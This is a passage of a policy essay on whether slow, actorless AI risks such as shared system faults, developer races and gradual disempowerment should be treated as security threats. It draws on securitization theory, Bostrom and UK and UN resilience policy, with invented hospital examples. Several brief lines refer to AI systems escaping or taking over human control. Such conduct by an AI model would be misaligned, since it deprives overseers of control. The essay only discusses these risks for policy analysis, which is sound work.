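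Much of this applies to the grid. The operators wanted to save money, and the supplier may well be a domestic company. To discover the shared fault in time, operators would need to compare their small failures and publish what they found, but a security agency might classify that information to keep it from enemies. Walt, who otherwise defends the traditional field, also complains that classification limits public access to facts about security issues.

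The comparison with the environment is imperfect because Deudney could draw a fairly clear line between pollution and war, whereas AI is useful for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks as well as for running power grids. Security agencies will be involved with AI regardless of who handles process risks, and they may deal with the same companies as the energy regulator. Keeping these agencies away from process risks alone would be harder than keeping them out of environmental policy.

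Wæver argues in *Securitization and Desecuritization* that when officials name something a security problem, they claim a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. The state and its elites ultimately decide how far that right extends, so people in power can use the label to take control of an issue. Security language also calls up an image of threat and defence, which divides people into "us" and "them". Like Deudney, Wæver sees a danger in this division, because people who look for a threat abroad may overlook their own part in a problem.

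Suppose the energy minister wins emergency powers to order operators off the shared system. She may prevent a blackout, but she may also choose the replacement without consultation, keep her reasons secret and favour a supplier with political connections. If the new product has a different fault, the operators will again share it, and outsiders will be less likely to find it. Relations with other countries could also suffer. If the minister presents dependence on AI as a foreign danger, voters may demand that their own companies move faster, which would strengthen the competition that reduces caution.

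Wæver allows that an economic or political development, and not only a military enemy, could be a security problem if it undermined a state's political order and so changed the terms of every other question. Gradual disempowerment would arguably qualify. He warns about the drawbacks of calling something a security problem, but a government could accept his whole analysis and still decide that a particular danger justified them.

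His warning also has less force if ordinary politics is failing. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, leaving the problem to ordinary politics means leaving it to institutions that the process is already weakening. Emergency powers might be no better, since they would strengthen a state that no longer depended much on its citizens. But if both forms of politics are damaged, the case for the ordinary one is less obvious than Wæver suggests.

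### Who would take responsibility instead

A poor fit between a risk and the available tools is a reason for someone else to take the lead on it. It does not make the risk smaller or justify spending less on it.

Defenders of the adversary-only position can reply that existing regulators can handle risks that don't come from an adversary. Energy regulators can deal with the grid, financial supervisors with banks, and competition authorities with an industry that depends on one supplier. The control of lead in food shows that an ordinary regulator can stop slow, dispersed harm without treating it as a security threat.

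This reply assumes that the other agencies have the necessary powers. An energy regulator may be able to give orders to operators but not to their software supplier. If the same company also supplies hospitals and banks, each regulator may see only the customers in its own sector, and perhaps none has the authority to ask how much of the country depends on the product. Somebody must also be able to act before anything has gone wrong, even though each operator's system has worked well so far.

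Money and expertise matter just as much. Taking a process risk off the security agenda does not give the energy regulator a larger budget or staff who understand AI. FAS recommends that governments build technical expertise, access to AI tools, coordination across fields and the ability to check claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances. It presents this as the foundation for its other proposals. Making an agency responsible for the shared fault when it lacks these things mainly changes who is blamed after the blackout.

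Competition between countries is even harder to leave to regulators, because a national regulator has no authority over a foreign developer. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would not keep a promise to pause dangerous AI work, since their armed forces want the capabilities that make it dangerous and nobody could yet verify that the other side had stopped. Diplomats might negotiate limits, but intelligence agencies would probably have to help check compliance, as they do in arms control. Even Walt's narrow definition of security studies includes arms control, because it affects the likelihood of war. Someone who wants to reserve security policy for adversaries could therefore support using it to help slow an AI race between rival states, while still leaving the grid to the energy regulator.

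## The case for treating harmful processes as security threats

When a hospital loses power, its generators have fuel for the same number of hours and patients on ventilators are in the same danger whether a hostile state or a faulty forecasting system caused the blackout. People who want security policy to cover process risks reason from cases like this. They understand security as protection from threats to survival. The presence of an enemy affects how a government should respond, but they don't think a threat needs an enemy to be a security matter.

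Walt feared that a broad definition of security would include everything from recessions to child abuse. A test that counts only threats to a state's survival is stricter. States routinely survive recessions, and they would survive a blackout of a day or two. The grid's shared fault would qualify only if it could cause an outage long or widespread enough to endanger the country's survival.

### Danger without an enemy

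The idea predates the current worry about AI. In 1993 the British academic Gwyn Prins edited a book on environmental insecurity called *Threats Without Enemies*, three years after Deudney warned against linking the environment to national security.

*An Age of Actorless Threats* (2020), an essay for the website Just Security, applied similar reasoning to COVID-19 and climate change. By then the virus had killed more than 200,000 Americans. If North Korea or Islamic State had done that, Hendrix and Bazilian point out, Washington would have set out to punish the attackers and deter others, backed by the world's most powerful armed forces, but nuclear missiles and a naval fleet were no use against a virus.

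They blame this partly on American strategy, which exists to identify armed opponents and to deter or coerce them. Governments also respond badly to slow harm. The attacks of 11 September 2001 transformed public opinion at once, whereas the damage from a pandemic or a changing climate comes from many smaller harms, much as in the accumulation model. And the agencies that know most about these dangers, such as the departments that manage forest fires on public land, seldom take part in security discussions.

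Hendrix and Bazilian would make actorless dangers a clear priority for diplomats, spies and soldiers, with retraining and new budgets. Military research and deployments would shift towards these dangers, and environmental and health agencies would work with the security apparatus under agreed procedures. The United States would also cooperate more with other countries and plan for disasters it cannot prevent. Hendrix and Bazilian accept that the security label carries risks, but they insist that securitizing an issue is not the same as militarizing it. *Actorless Threats* (Bazilian, Goldthau and Westphal, 2021) extended the call for new tools to democracies in general.

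For the grid, this would include the energy regulator in the government's decisions about security priorities and funding. That would address one objection to leaving process risks to ordinary regulators, which is that they may lack the budget and authority to deal with them. But the regulator may not need the security label to get either, since a prime minister could order the same agencies to cooperate without it.

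The line between securitizing and militarizing is also less clear than the essay suggests, because several of its own remedies involve the armed forces. It also sometimes returns to the language of war. Hendrix and Bazilian endorse the argument that America lacked the clear strategic goal of eliminating the coronavirus, and that it should have put defeating the virus ahead of restarting the economy. Most process risks from AI have no comparable goal. For example, a government would want to reduce the grid operators' dependence on one forecasting system without giving up the system's benefits.

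### Humanity as the thing to protect

Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed a framework for security policy centred on the survival of humanity. He thought the two existing frameworks had serious limitations, and neither is designed to protect the species. National security protects the state, and human security, a term the United Nations popularised in the 1990s, protects individuals from dangers such as hunger and violence.

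He is concerned with "anthropogenic existential threats", which originate in human agency and could cause the collapse of civilisation or, at worst, human extinction. The framework therefore excludes asteroid strikes but can include harmful processes, because agency requires only that people's actions produce the danger, not that anyone intends the result. For example, it would include a set of companies that gradually made humanity unable to look after itself.

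Sears would seek protection through broad capabilities combined with mutual restraint and resilience. The two AI developers in the earlier payoff table lacked mutual restraint, and resilience resembles the repair rate in the accumulation model. States would remain important providers of security, alongside global political institutions. Policymakers would plan across generations, so that they could account for slow processes that an annual threat assessment would miss.

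Sears also warned that governments could make existential threats worse by treating them as matters of national security. With AI, that could speed up the race between rival states. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the fear of sabotage to deter governments from racing. Sears would instead have governments see their shared survival as at stake. This addresses the motive for racing more directly, but it gives a distrustful government less reason to believe that the other side will stop.

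The framework covers fewer process risks than its name may suggest. A national blackout would fall far short of the collapse of civilisation, as would most frauds, market crashes and failures of public services, so the framework could cover them only as part of something larger. Sears did think that societies might be more fragile than people assumed. Belfield's tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023), written after Sears's death that year, quotes his remark early in the COVID-19 pandemic that it doesn't take millions of deaths to put serious pressure on social systems. This supports the idea that modest shocks can do wide damage, though pressure on a system is far from collapse.

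Securitization scholars had mostly studied the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat one another as friends or enemies. It is fairly easy to persuade a nation that another nation threatens it, but much harder to find an audience for a threat to all of humanity, because people do not belong to a world political community in the way they belong to a country. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) looked at what lies between these levels and called securitization above the middle level "macrosecuritization".

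The thing to be protected can be smaller than all of humanity. During the Cold War, each bloc claimed to defend a way of life shared by many countries, and that larger struggle shaped how governments understood many local conflicts. Buzan and Wæver call the pattern formed by such connected claims a "security constellation".

Suppose the energy minister found that dozens of countries relied on the same faulty system. At home she had to convince parliament, but to macrosecuritize the problem she would have to convince foreign governments that they faced a common danger. Some of them might already see her country's AI industry as a threat to their own, and they might take her warning as an attempt to drive a foreign supplier out of the market.

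*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* concludes that the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change have so far failed. It attributes these failures partly to the assumption in modern societies, and particularly in the system of sovereign states, that the future has no fixed end. Warnings that humanity's time may be finite conflict with this assumption. The record is more mixed in Sears's later research, which asked why the great powers had accepted some existential threats as grounds for extraordinary action but rejected others.

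### Small gains that add up to ruin

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the most precise account of how a process could threaten survival. Bostrom asks whether technological progress will eventually produce something that devastates civilisation by default. He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

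Bostrom calls the default condition, which is roughly the world as it is now, "semi-anarchic". States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal. Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require cooperation when their vital interests conflict. People also have varied motives, and while many pursue money or status, a very few are willing to destroy everything. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

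Bostrom's "Type-2b" vulnerability is very close to a process risk. Many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. He illustrates it with an imaginary version of climate change in which the same emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C. No single driver or factory owner could cause that much warming, and it could happen without any of them wanting it.

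Moral appeals would help little. Bostrom imagines an action that saves anyone who takes it part of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half the world's people take it. He suspects that a small saving, perhaps less than 1%, would tempt half of them. Even if a huge rise in altruism doubled the required saving from 1% to 2%, this would prevent disaster only if the action saved people between 1% and 2% of their income. If it saved them more, half the world would still take it. Businesses that could cut their costs substantially by replacing workers with AI would presumably be at least as hard to dissuade.

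The most notorious part of Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. But he offers it mainly as an answer to a different danger, a technology so destructive and easy to use that one malicious person could destroy a city.

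He thinks such surveillance is usually unnecessary for many small harms. Dangerous emissions take time to build up, so a government can penalise polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape. He makes an exception for behaviour that is very hard to observe. By this reasoning, a regulator could deal with the grid operators by checking what software they had bought. Petty AI-enabled fraud would be harder to police, because the fraudsters hide what they do.

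Global governance matters more for harmful processes. A state that enforced every environmental rule at home would still suffer if others refused to adopt the same rules, and each state would be tempted to rely on the others' efforts. Bostrom thinks an effective global institution could compel every state to do its part. Whether one is needed depends on whether the incentives cross borders. A single country could diversify its own power grid, but it could not end an international race to automate.

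Competition between a few powerful AI developers better fits another of Bostrom's categories, "Type-2a", in which powerful actors can cause devastation themselves and have incentives to risk it, even if they don't want it. Scientists on the Manhattan Project calculated that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had instead found a 1% chance that it would, and had needed ten more years of study to settle the matter. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would build the bomb first. An agreement could remove much of the danger in such cases because only a few actors are involved, unlike in the case of millions of drivers.

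Bostrom makes a strong argument for preparing early. International agreements can take decades, but protection may be needed very soon after a danger becomes obvious, or even before. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear war might destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. This supports his point about delay but also raises doubts about the remedy, because if states could not build effective global governance in response to an obvious danger, they may not build it in advance for a more disputed one.

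He also says almost nothing about the drawbacks of his proposals and does not claim that the benefits outweigh them. He does accept that surveillance could protect despots and discourage unpopular opinions, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative.

### AI on the international security agenda

Scientists have started to speak about AI on behalf of all humanity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading researchers from China, Western countries and elsewhere. In Beijing in March 2024, participants compared the cooperation needed on AI to the work between scientists and governments that helped prevent nuclear war. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a global public good and warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for everyone. They proposed that national AI safety authorities agree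 on emergency preparations, including incident reporting and plans for responding if an AI system crosses a danger threshold.

These statements are about protecting humanity, but they focus on what individual AI systems might do or help someone do. A threshold for dangerous capabilities might not reveal that thousands of harmless-looking systems share a fault, or that companies are slowly becoming unable to manage without them.

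The UN Security Council could in principle go further, because it can impose binding measures on states once it finds a threat to international peace. It can make that finding without a hostile actor, as it did in 2014 when it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. However, that resolution mainly urged countries to send help and lift travel restrictions.

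The United Kingdom convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. At the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern AI and mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's climate panel as possible models. Russia questioned whether the Council was the right place for the discussion. The United States called another meeting in December 2024, and South Korea held a high-level debate in September 2025, where the American representative rejected centralised international control of AI. None of the three meetings produced a resolution. In securitization theory's terms, several speakers made a securitizing move, but the audience did not agree to exceptional measures.

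AI bodies built on the models that Guterres mentioned would have very different powers. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the Security Council, whereas the climate panel assesses scientific evidence and gives no orders. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI, which is closer to the climate panel, and a regular dialogue in which governments can discuss AI. Neither the expert panel nor the dialogue can require a company or a state to change anything.

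Guterres had also proposed an emergency platform for "complex global shocks", meaning crises that seriously harm many countries and several parts of society at once. He first suggested it in 2021 and set out the details in March 2023. He wanted the General Assembly to give him standing authority to activate the platform when a large enough shock occurred. The platform would have brought together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and others to coordinate their response and make commitments. It would not have been a permanent institution, and it could not have overridden national governments or the Security Council.

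The possible triggers included major disruption in cyberspace, so a failure that spread through AI systems in many countries might well have qualified. A slow process would have fitted less easily, because it might have given the Secretary-General no obvious moment to activate anything.

Governments did not give the UN Secretary-General advance authority to convene a temporary emergency platform during complex global shocks. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, they recognised the need for a better response to such shocks and asked him to consider ways to strengthen it within the UN's existing powers. The platform would have had no power to compel anyone, so their unwillingness to authorise it in advance suggests they are far from the kind of global governance that Bostrom describes.

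### Who would speak for humanity

Responding to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) welcome his attempt to think carefully about security but doubt that governments can safely extend it to the whole species. They object first to the idea of a single humanity. Some people do far more than others to create danger, and some face far more of it. A household with solar panels and a battery, for example, might barely notice a blackout. People who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation have also excluded others from it, sometimes violently. Somebody has to decide what humanity's interests are, and Hobson and Corry fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

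They also object to treating risks as if they were threats. A threat suggests a direct, imminent danger, whereas a risk may concern distant conditions that make harm possible. Corry developed the idea of riskification around this distinction. If governments used emergency powers against everything that might lead to disaster, security measures could become "all-pervasive". Governments would also struggle to know when to stop, because the possibility of a future accident does not end as a war can. The energy minister could give up her powers once operators had replaced the faulty system, but she could just as easily argue that the next system might have a fault too.

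Hobson and Corry's third concern is that the habits of national security might carry over to planetary security. Sears held that the logic of security stays the same whatever is being protected. Hobson and Corry reply that this logic developed around sovereign states and could bring with it the division into "us" and "them" that Wæver warned about. In practice, a small security elite from the strongest countries might run planetary security and extend the existing hierarchy.

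They cite the Vulnerable World Hypothesis as a warning that this approach leads to worldwide surveillance and pre-emptive policing. That fairly describes Bostrom's answer to malicious individuals. It is a less fair description of his answer to the many small harms that resemble a process risk, for which he thinks ordinary penalties are often enough. Their worry about powerful states fits his view better. He says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be satisfactory if one dominant superpower could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire enough emergency.

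Sears conceded part of the first objection. In a 2020 exchange that Belfield quotes, he called his own work "guilty of papering-over difference" and said that different communities might prioritize different threats and imagine different responses. He concluded that treating existential risk as a global priority required a truly global discussion. Such a discussion would help only if the people most exposed to a danger could influence the decision, and they have little opportunity to do so in Security Council meetings.

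His framework offers a better reply to the other two objections. Sears wanted an alternative to national security because he thought the national version could increase the danger, and he relied on mutual restraint and resilience for protection. Neither requires a world police force. Mutual restraint would also constrain the strongest states most. In a later paper, Sears identified the United States, Russia and China as the countries with the material capacity to destroy humanity. Lewis-Jones, in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, applies the framework to nuclear weapons and looks to "common security" among the great powers, in which rivals seek safety together.

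This reply shows that existential security need not mean a global security state, but it doesn't show how to prevent one. The three countries Sears identified would have to restrain themselves, and each can veto any Security Council resolution that would require them to.

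## The case for reducing vulnerability instead of naming a threat

A hospital can install a backup generator without emergency powers and without first deciding whether blackouts are a security threat. People who take a third position on process risks want more policy of this kind. They would spend less effort arguing over what counts as a threat and more fixing the weaknesses that let a failure turn into a disaster.

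### Governing the conditions that make harm possible

The theoretical version of this position comes from research on securitization. Some scholars had suggested that risk was becoming the new security, with governments making exceptional measures permanent and using them against hypothetical dangers. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Corry responded that securitization theory had not properly separated threats from risks. He proposed riskification as a distinct process and used climate change as his main case.

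Securitization produces a plan to defend something against an outside threat, while riskification produces "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm" (Corry, quoted in Morsut and Engen, 2023, *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*). Because a risk may have many sources and no date, officials look for dependencies and weaknesses and try to reduce them permanently. They act before anyone can prove that harm is coming, and they leave safety margins. For example, a grid operator might hold more power in reserve than its forecasts call for, in case the forecasts are wrong.

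In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) adapt a three-way distinction from Rhinard and colleagues (2024). The last row of the table applies the distinction to a country whose hospitals all depend on one AI supplier.

| | Threat-based security | Risk-based security | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How officials describe the problem** | Direct harm that endangers survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something to measure and adjust like any other issue |
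| **What they aim for** | Defence against an external threat | Better governance and resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
| **What this justifies** | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Compromise |
| **Hospitals with one AI supplier** | Ministers order hospitals off the product by decree | Every hospital must keep a tested fallback | The health ministry weighs a second supplier against more nurses |

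Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used these categories to study 25 American texts about AI by government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Passages about regulation also mentioned risk 66 times but an adversary only once. Passages about militarisation mentioned risk 27 times and an adversary 18 times. The researchers conclude that managing risks allows more lasting and cooperative policy than identifying threats. The counts show that the texts rarely discussed regulation and adversaries together, but a study of language can't show which policies worked better.

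The boundary between the first two columns is also less firm than it looks in the table. Morsut and Engen give COVID-19 lockdowns and mask mandates as examples of riskification, because governments announced them openly and the public largely accepted them as legitimate, but many people would call a lockdown an exceptional measure. Because riskification aims at permanent change, a safety rule can stay in force for decades without anyone reviewing whether its benefits still justify its burdens.

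### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The formula in which threat equals intent times capability gave the shared grid fault a score of zero. Researchers on disasters use a different formula, which Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) apply to human extinction in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*:

Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, whether or not anyone intends harm. Vulnerability is a weakness in the affected society, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach that society. An earthquake is a hazard, a badly built town is vulnerable to it, and the town is exposed only if it stands in an earthquake zone.

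Suppose 100 hospitals use the same AI system to read emergency scans and decide which patients doctors should see first. Each hospital has 50 such patients a day. The hazard is a faulty update that puts the system out of action for a day, and the chance of this in any year is 10%. The exposure is 5,000 patients. The vulnerability is the share of them who come to serious harm because staff can't sort the cases quickly enough without the system, say 4%. The numbers are invented, and the expected harm per year is:

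0.1 × 0.04 × 5,000 = 20 patients

Nobody is harmed in most years, but a failure harms 200 people in a day. A health ministry can lower the figure by working on any of the three terms. It can press the supplier to test updates, train staff to cope without the system, or reduce the number of hospitals that use it.

Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise, which suits process risks well. Some exist because nobody acted, as when no hospital ever wrote a plan for working without the AI. Others are by-products of what people did. Liu and colleagues put centralised and uniform power grids in this group, and hospitals that all bought the cheapest good product would belong there too. Still others are deliberate, as when intelligence services learn of a flaw in the software that runs critical infrastructure and keep it secret, hoping to use it against a rival state. This complicates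 the case for putting security agencies in charge of process risks, since an agency that hunts adversaries may have reasons to leave a shared weakness in place.

Liu and colleagues accept that no amount of preparation would help against a few enormous hazards, such as a physics experiment that made our part of space uninhabitable, so policy has to deal with those hazards directly. Process risks are rarely like that, but some could have irreversible outcomes. If people had already lost their influence over the economy and the state, as in gradual disempowerment, a recovery plan would come too late, and there might be nobody with the power to carry it out.

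This is a serious objection to resilience understood as bouncing back. It has less force against riskification, which also includes precaution. Irreversible losses often have a reversible stage, and the hospitals are a small-scale example. Doctors who stop reading scans lose the skill gradually, and at first some practice can restore it. Once the last experienced doctors have retired, restoring it could take a decade of training. To keep the skill recoverable, a ministry would have to pay for practice while the AI was working well and the practice looked like a waste of money.

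### A register of slow risks

Governments need to document a weakness before they can reduce it. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, describes 26 long-term risks, from climate change to antimicrobial resistance. It accompanies the National Risk Register, which covers acute emergencies. Officials decided that ordinary estimates of probability and impact work less well for slow, systemic risks. They used scenarios and workshops instead, and mapped how the risks affect one another.

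AI has its own entry, which focuses on the most capable systems and covers biased outputs, disinformation, fraud, job losses and a possible arms race that would make international agreement harder. Its three examples of vulnerabilities are biased data, repetitive jobs that AI could automate, and easier cyberattacks, and they don't include a fault shared by thousands of users.

The closest the UK Government comes is a warning, under the heading of the dominance of global technology companies, about dependence on a small group of providers. It notes that two companies held 70–90% of the British cloud computing market in 2023. Most of the remedies it lists concern competition, such as new powers for the competition authority, and it also aims to have a trillion-dollar British technology company by 2035. More competition might eventually give hospitals a choice of supplier, but it would not prepare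 them for a system failure.

The register comes with an exercise that would help more. An organisation picks several risks, imagines how they might combine, follows the consequences from one year to twenty years ahead, and then decides what to change. A hospital could combine dependence on one AI supplier with the register's entry on skills shortages. In the first year the AI saves time. After three years the hospital leaves posts for scan readers empty, and after ten it has too few people to manage a day without the system. The hospital would miss this danger if it considered each risk separately.

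The register can't make anyone act. The government says its example remedies may not represent current policy, and a hospital is free to ignore the exercise.

### Second suppliers, fallbacks and spare beds

Suppose the ministry requires each hospital to have a manual fallback: paper procedures, a few doctors on call to read scans, and regular drills in which staff work for some hours without the AI. If this cuts the share of patients harmed from 4% to 2%, a failure harms 100 people instead of 200, and the expected number harmed falls from 20 a year to 10. The drills matter more than the paper procedures, because staff who have never worked without the AI will be slow when it fails.

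Dividing the hospitals among more suppliers doesn't change the average harm, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 firms. Suppose four companies each serve 25 hospitals, and each company's system has an independent 10% chance of failing for a day during the year. One failure now harms 50 people, but four systems could fail, so the expected harm is still 20 people a year. The chance of at least one failure rises from 10% to about 34%.

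Using several suppliers is worthwhile mainly because when one product fails, hospitals using the others keep working. If each of the 75 unaffected hospitals can take ten extra emergency patients, together they can take 750 of the 1,250 patients whose own hospitals are in trouble. If those patients are treated in time, only 500 remain at risk and 20 come to harm instead of 50. Expected harm then falls to 8 patients a year, ignoring the rare days when two systems fail together. If every hospital used the same product, spare beds would be nearly useless for this purpose because there would be no unaffected hospital to send patients to.

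The calculation depends on the four systems failing independently. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and all four suppliers might rent computers from the same cloud provider. A ministry that counted brand names could believe it had four independent systems when, for some purposes, it had one. It would need to ask suppliers what each product was built on and where it ran, which they may not want to disclose.

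All three measures also cost money every year, because hospitals must pay doctors to read scans that a machine has already read and maintain beds that usually stand empty. Hospitals under pressure to cut costs, whether from competitors or a treasury, will be tempted to drop the measures after a few years without a serious failure. A rule that binds every hospital is likely to last longer than advice because the incentive that created the dependence remains.

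### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to check for gaps in a government's approach to AI risk. Most proposals for controlling advanced AI try to change what developers build or who can use it. Bernardi and colleagues think this will get harder as training costs fall. Training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took an estimated $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. They want society to also adapt by reducing the harm from AI already in circulation.

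They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to the point at which it interrupts the harm. In their running example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up secrets. The company can avoid the attack by making staff contact details hard to find, or defend against it by training staff to recognise such emails. As a remedy, it can plant false documents on its servers so that the theft does less damage if the criminal gets in anyway.

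The scheme also applies to the hospitals, where there is no attacker. They could avoid some harm by requiring a doctor's agreement before the AI sends a patient home. As a defence, they could have the most urgent scans read a second time to catch mistakes before they affect treatment. As a remedy, they could keep records that let them trace and recall every patient whom a faulty version had assessed. Going through the three stages shows that a plan made only for outages would leave a gap, because the manual fallback and the spare beds do not help when the system keeps running but makes errors that nobody notices.

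Bernardi and colleagues apply the scheme to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. They don't claim that the measures they suggest would work, only that the scheme helps people think of them. Their best evidence that societies can adapt is that British pedestrian deaths rose with the spread of cars and later fell, partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns. Governments did not need to treat traffic as a threat to survival to make this progress. But they learned from a great many separate crashes over several decades, and a fault shared across AI systems may not give them that opportunity.

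### What existed by 2026

Britain shows roughly how far a willing government had gone. Besides the register, it had an AI Security Institute to test advanced systems and, since 2024, a Laboratory for AI Security Research. The first objective of the Cabinet Office's Resilience Action Plan (2025) is to assess the country's resilience continuously. After the public inquiry into COVID-19, the UK Government (2025) agreed that emergencies affecting the whole system, such as a national power cut, need stronger central direction. Ministers decide collectively on catastrophic risks in a branch of the National Security Council devoted to resilience. The British government therefore manages these risks partly within its security institutions, but it does so through planning and coordination.

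In June 2026 the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* gave policymakers five possible futures to test their plans against. These range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to very fast progress with widespread job losses and severe risks, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

Most of this is assessment and coordination. It may lead to second suppliers and spare beds, but it doesn't pay for them, and it is hard to tell how much money any government has set aside specifically for resilience to AI failures. Climate policy is further along. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

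It is also hard to know how much resilience would be enough. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) designed a prototype for measuring how well a country could withstand risks from advanced AI, with separate indicators for existing weaknesses, the ability to cope with a shock, and policies that adjust the country to the risk over the longer term. In a trial on Australia, they found several things to improve, including medical stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies. But they couldn't say whether Australia was doing well or badly, because they had no agreed standard of resilience and no scores from other countries. The trial covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, all of which have an attacker. Anyone who wanted to measure resilience to process risks would first have to choose new indicators, perhaps the share of hospitals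 that could work for a day without their main AI supplier.

### Resilience without a security label

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support resilience because they see AI as a technology like electricity, which was powerful but changed the economy only as factories and offices reorganised around it. FAS describes this position, set out in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, as one of three main views of AI's future. The others are that AI is overhyped and that future systems may escape human control. On the "normal technology" view, the main dangers come from brittle systems, uneven adoption, people who trust machines too readily, and powerful tools in more hands.

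If AI spreads through institutions at their usual pace of change, there is time to adapt, and the people who already run hospitals and power grids are best placed to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that because experts disagree deeply about where AI is heading, governments should prefer measures that help in many different futures. A hospital that can work without its AI is better off in nearly all of them.

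They contrast this with nonproliferation, which would limit the most powerful AI to a few trusted developers. That might keep it from some criminals but would also leave everyone else dependent on fewer suppliers. A government that restricted AI to stop an adversary could therefore make a shared failure worse. This argument doesn't require anyone to declare AI a threat to survival.

The weak point of this approach is that resilience takes time to build, and AI may be adopted faster. By June 2026 the Government Office for Science considered that AI had already transformed software development and cybersecurity, and that millions of people were using it throughout the day. Hospitals may well move more slowly than software firms, because they have regulators and patients to satisfy. But if a hospital can hand its scans to an AI in one year and needs ten years to train a doctor who could replace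 it, even this slower adoption could happen before a fallback is ready.

FAS draws on more than the normal view, and resilience is only one of the five pillars of its policy. The others are testing and early warning, controls on the technology itself, rules for its use in high-risk settings, and measures that favour defenders over attackers. For resilience, it calls for stronger cyber defences, public health plans and agreed ways of communicating in a crisis. It adds that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

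That warning applies to the hospitals' plan. With a manual fallback, the expected harm fell from 20 patients a year to 10. But the supplier might notice that its failures do less damage and attract fewer complaints, and test its updates less carefully. If the chance of a failure doubled to 20%, the expected harm would return to 0.2 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 20 patients a year. The supplier would save money and the hospitals would pay for the drills, but patients would be no safer than they were without the fallback.

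Some critics think resilience policy in general tends to work like this. The political theorist Mark Neocleous has claimed that it serves state control and capitalism. *Resilience as the policing of critique* calls this claim powerful but somewhat ready-made, since no particular group promoted resilience thinking as it became influential. That answers the charge about motives but doesn't change the supplier's incentive, because a policy can let a company off lightly even if nobody designed it to.

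The remedy is to reduce the vulnerability while still working to reduce the hazard. The ministry could charge the supplier for the hospitals' fallback, or fine it for each day of failure, so that careless testing was no longer cheap. Either measure would require the ministry to hold the supplier responsible for part of a danger that the supplier neither intended nor controlled.

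## The case for making identifiable organisations answer for the process

When a faulty update disables the scan-reading system in 100 hospitals, several organisations could each have prevented some of the harm. The supplier decided how thoroughly to test the update, each hospital decided whether to keep a fallback, and the health ministry decided whether to ask how many hospitals used the same product. The law can give each of them a duty, even though none of them controlled the whole danger.

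People who take the fourth position on process risks argue that a process may have no author, but it passes through organisations. A government can require those organisations to test products, report failures and pay for damage without having to prove that anyone meant harm. Regulators limit lead in food on the same basis.

A duty can also correct the incentive that weakened the hospitals' plan by leading the supplier to test its updates less carefully. Suppose proper testing costs the supplier $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a failure from 20% back to 10%. If the ministry fines the supplier for each failure, testing saves the supplier an average of 10% of the fine each year, so the fine must exceed $20 million for testing to be worth its cost. To set the fine, the ministry needs a rough idea of how much testing helps, but it doesn't have to work out who caused the hospitals'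 dependence.

### Why the duties usually fall on developers

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose models. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a model acquires its capabilities during training, every product built on the model inherits them, and nobody can see all of them from a single application. Whether a model can generate sexual images of children, for example, depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the images may appear anywhere in the world.

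Developers are few enough to regulate, know more about their models than anyone else, and can change them. When a developer fixes a fault, the fix reaches every customer. Otherwise, thousands of customers would each have to find the fault and work around it.

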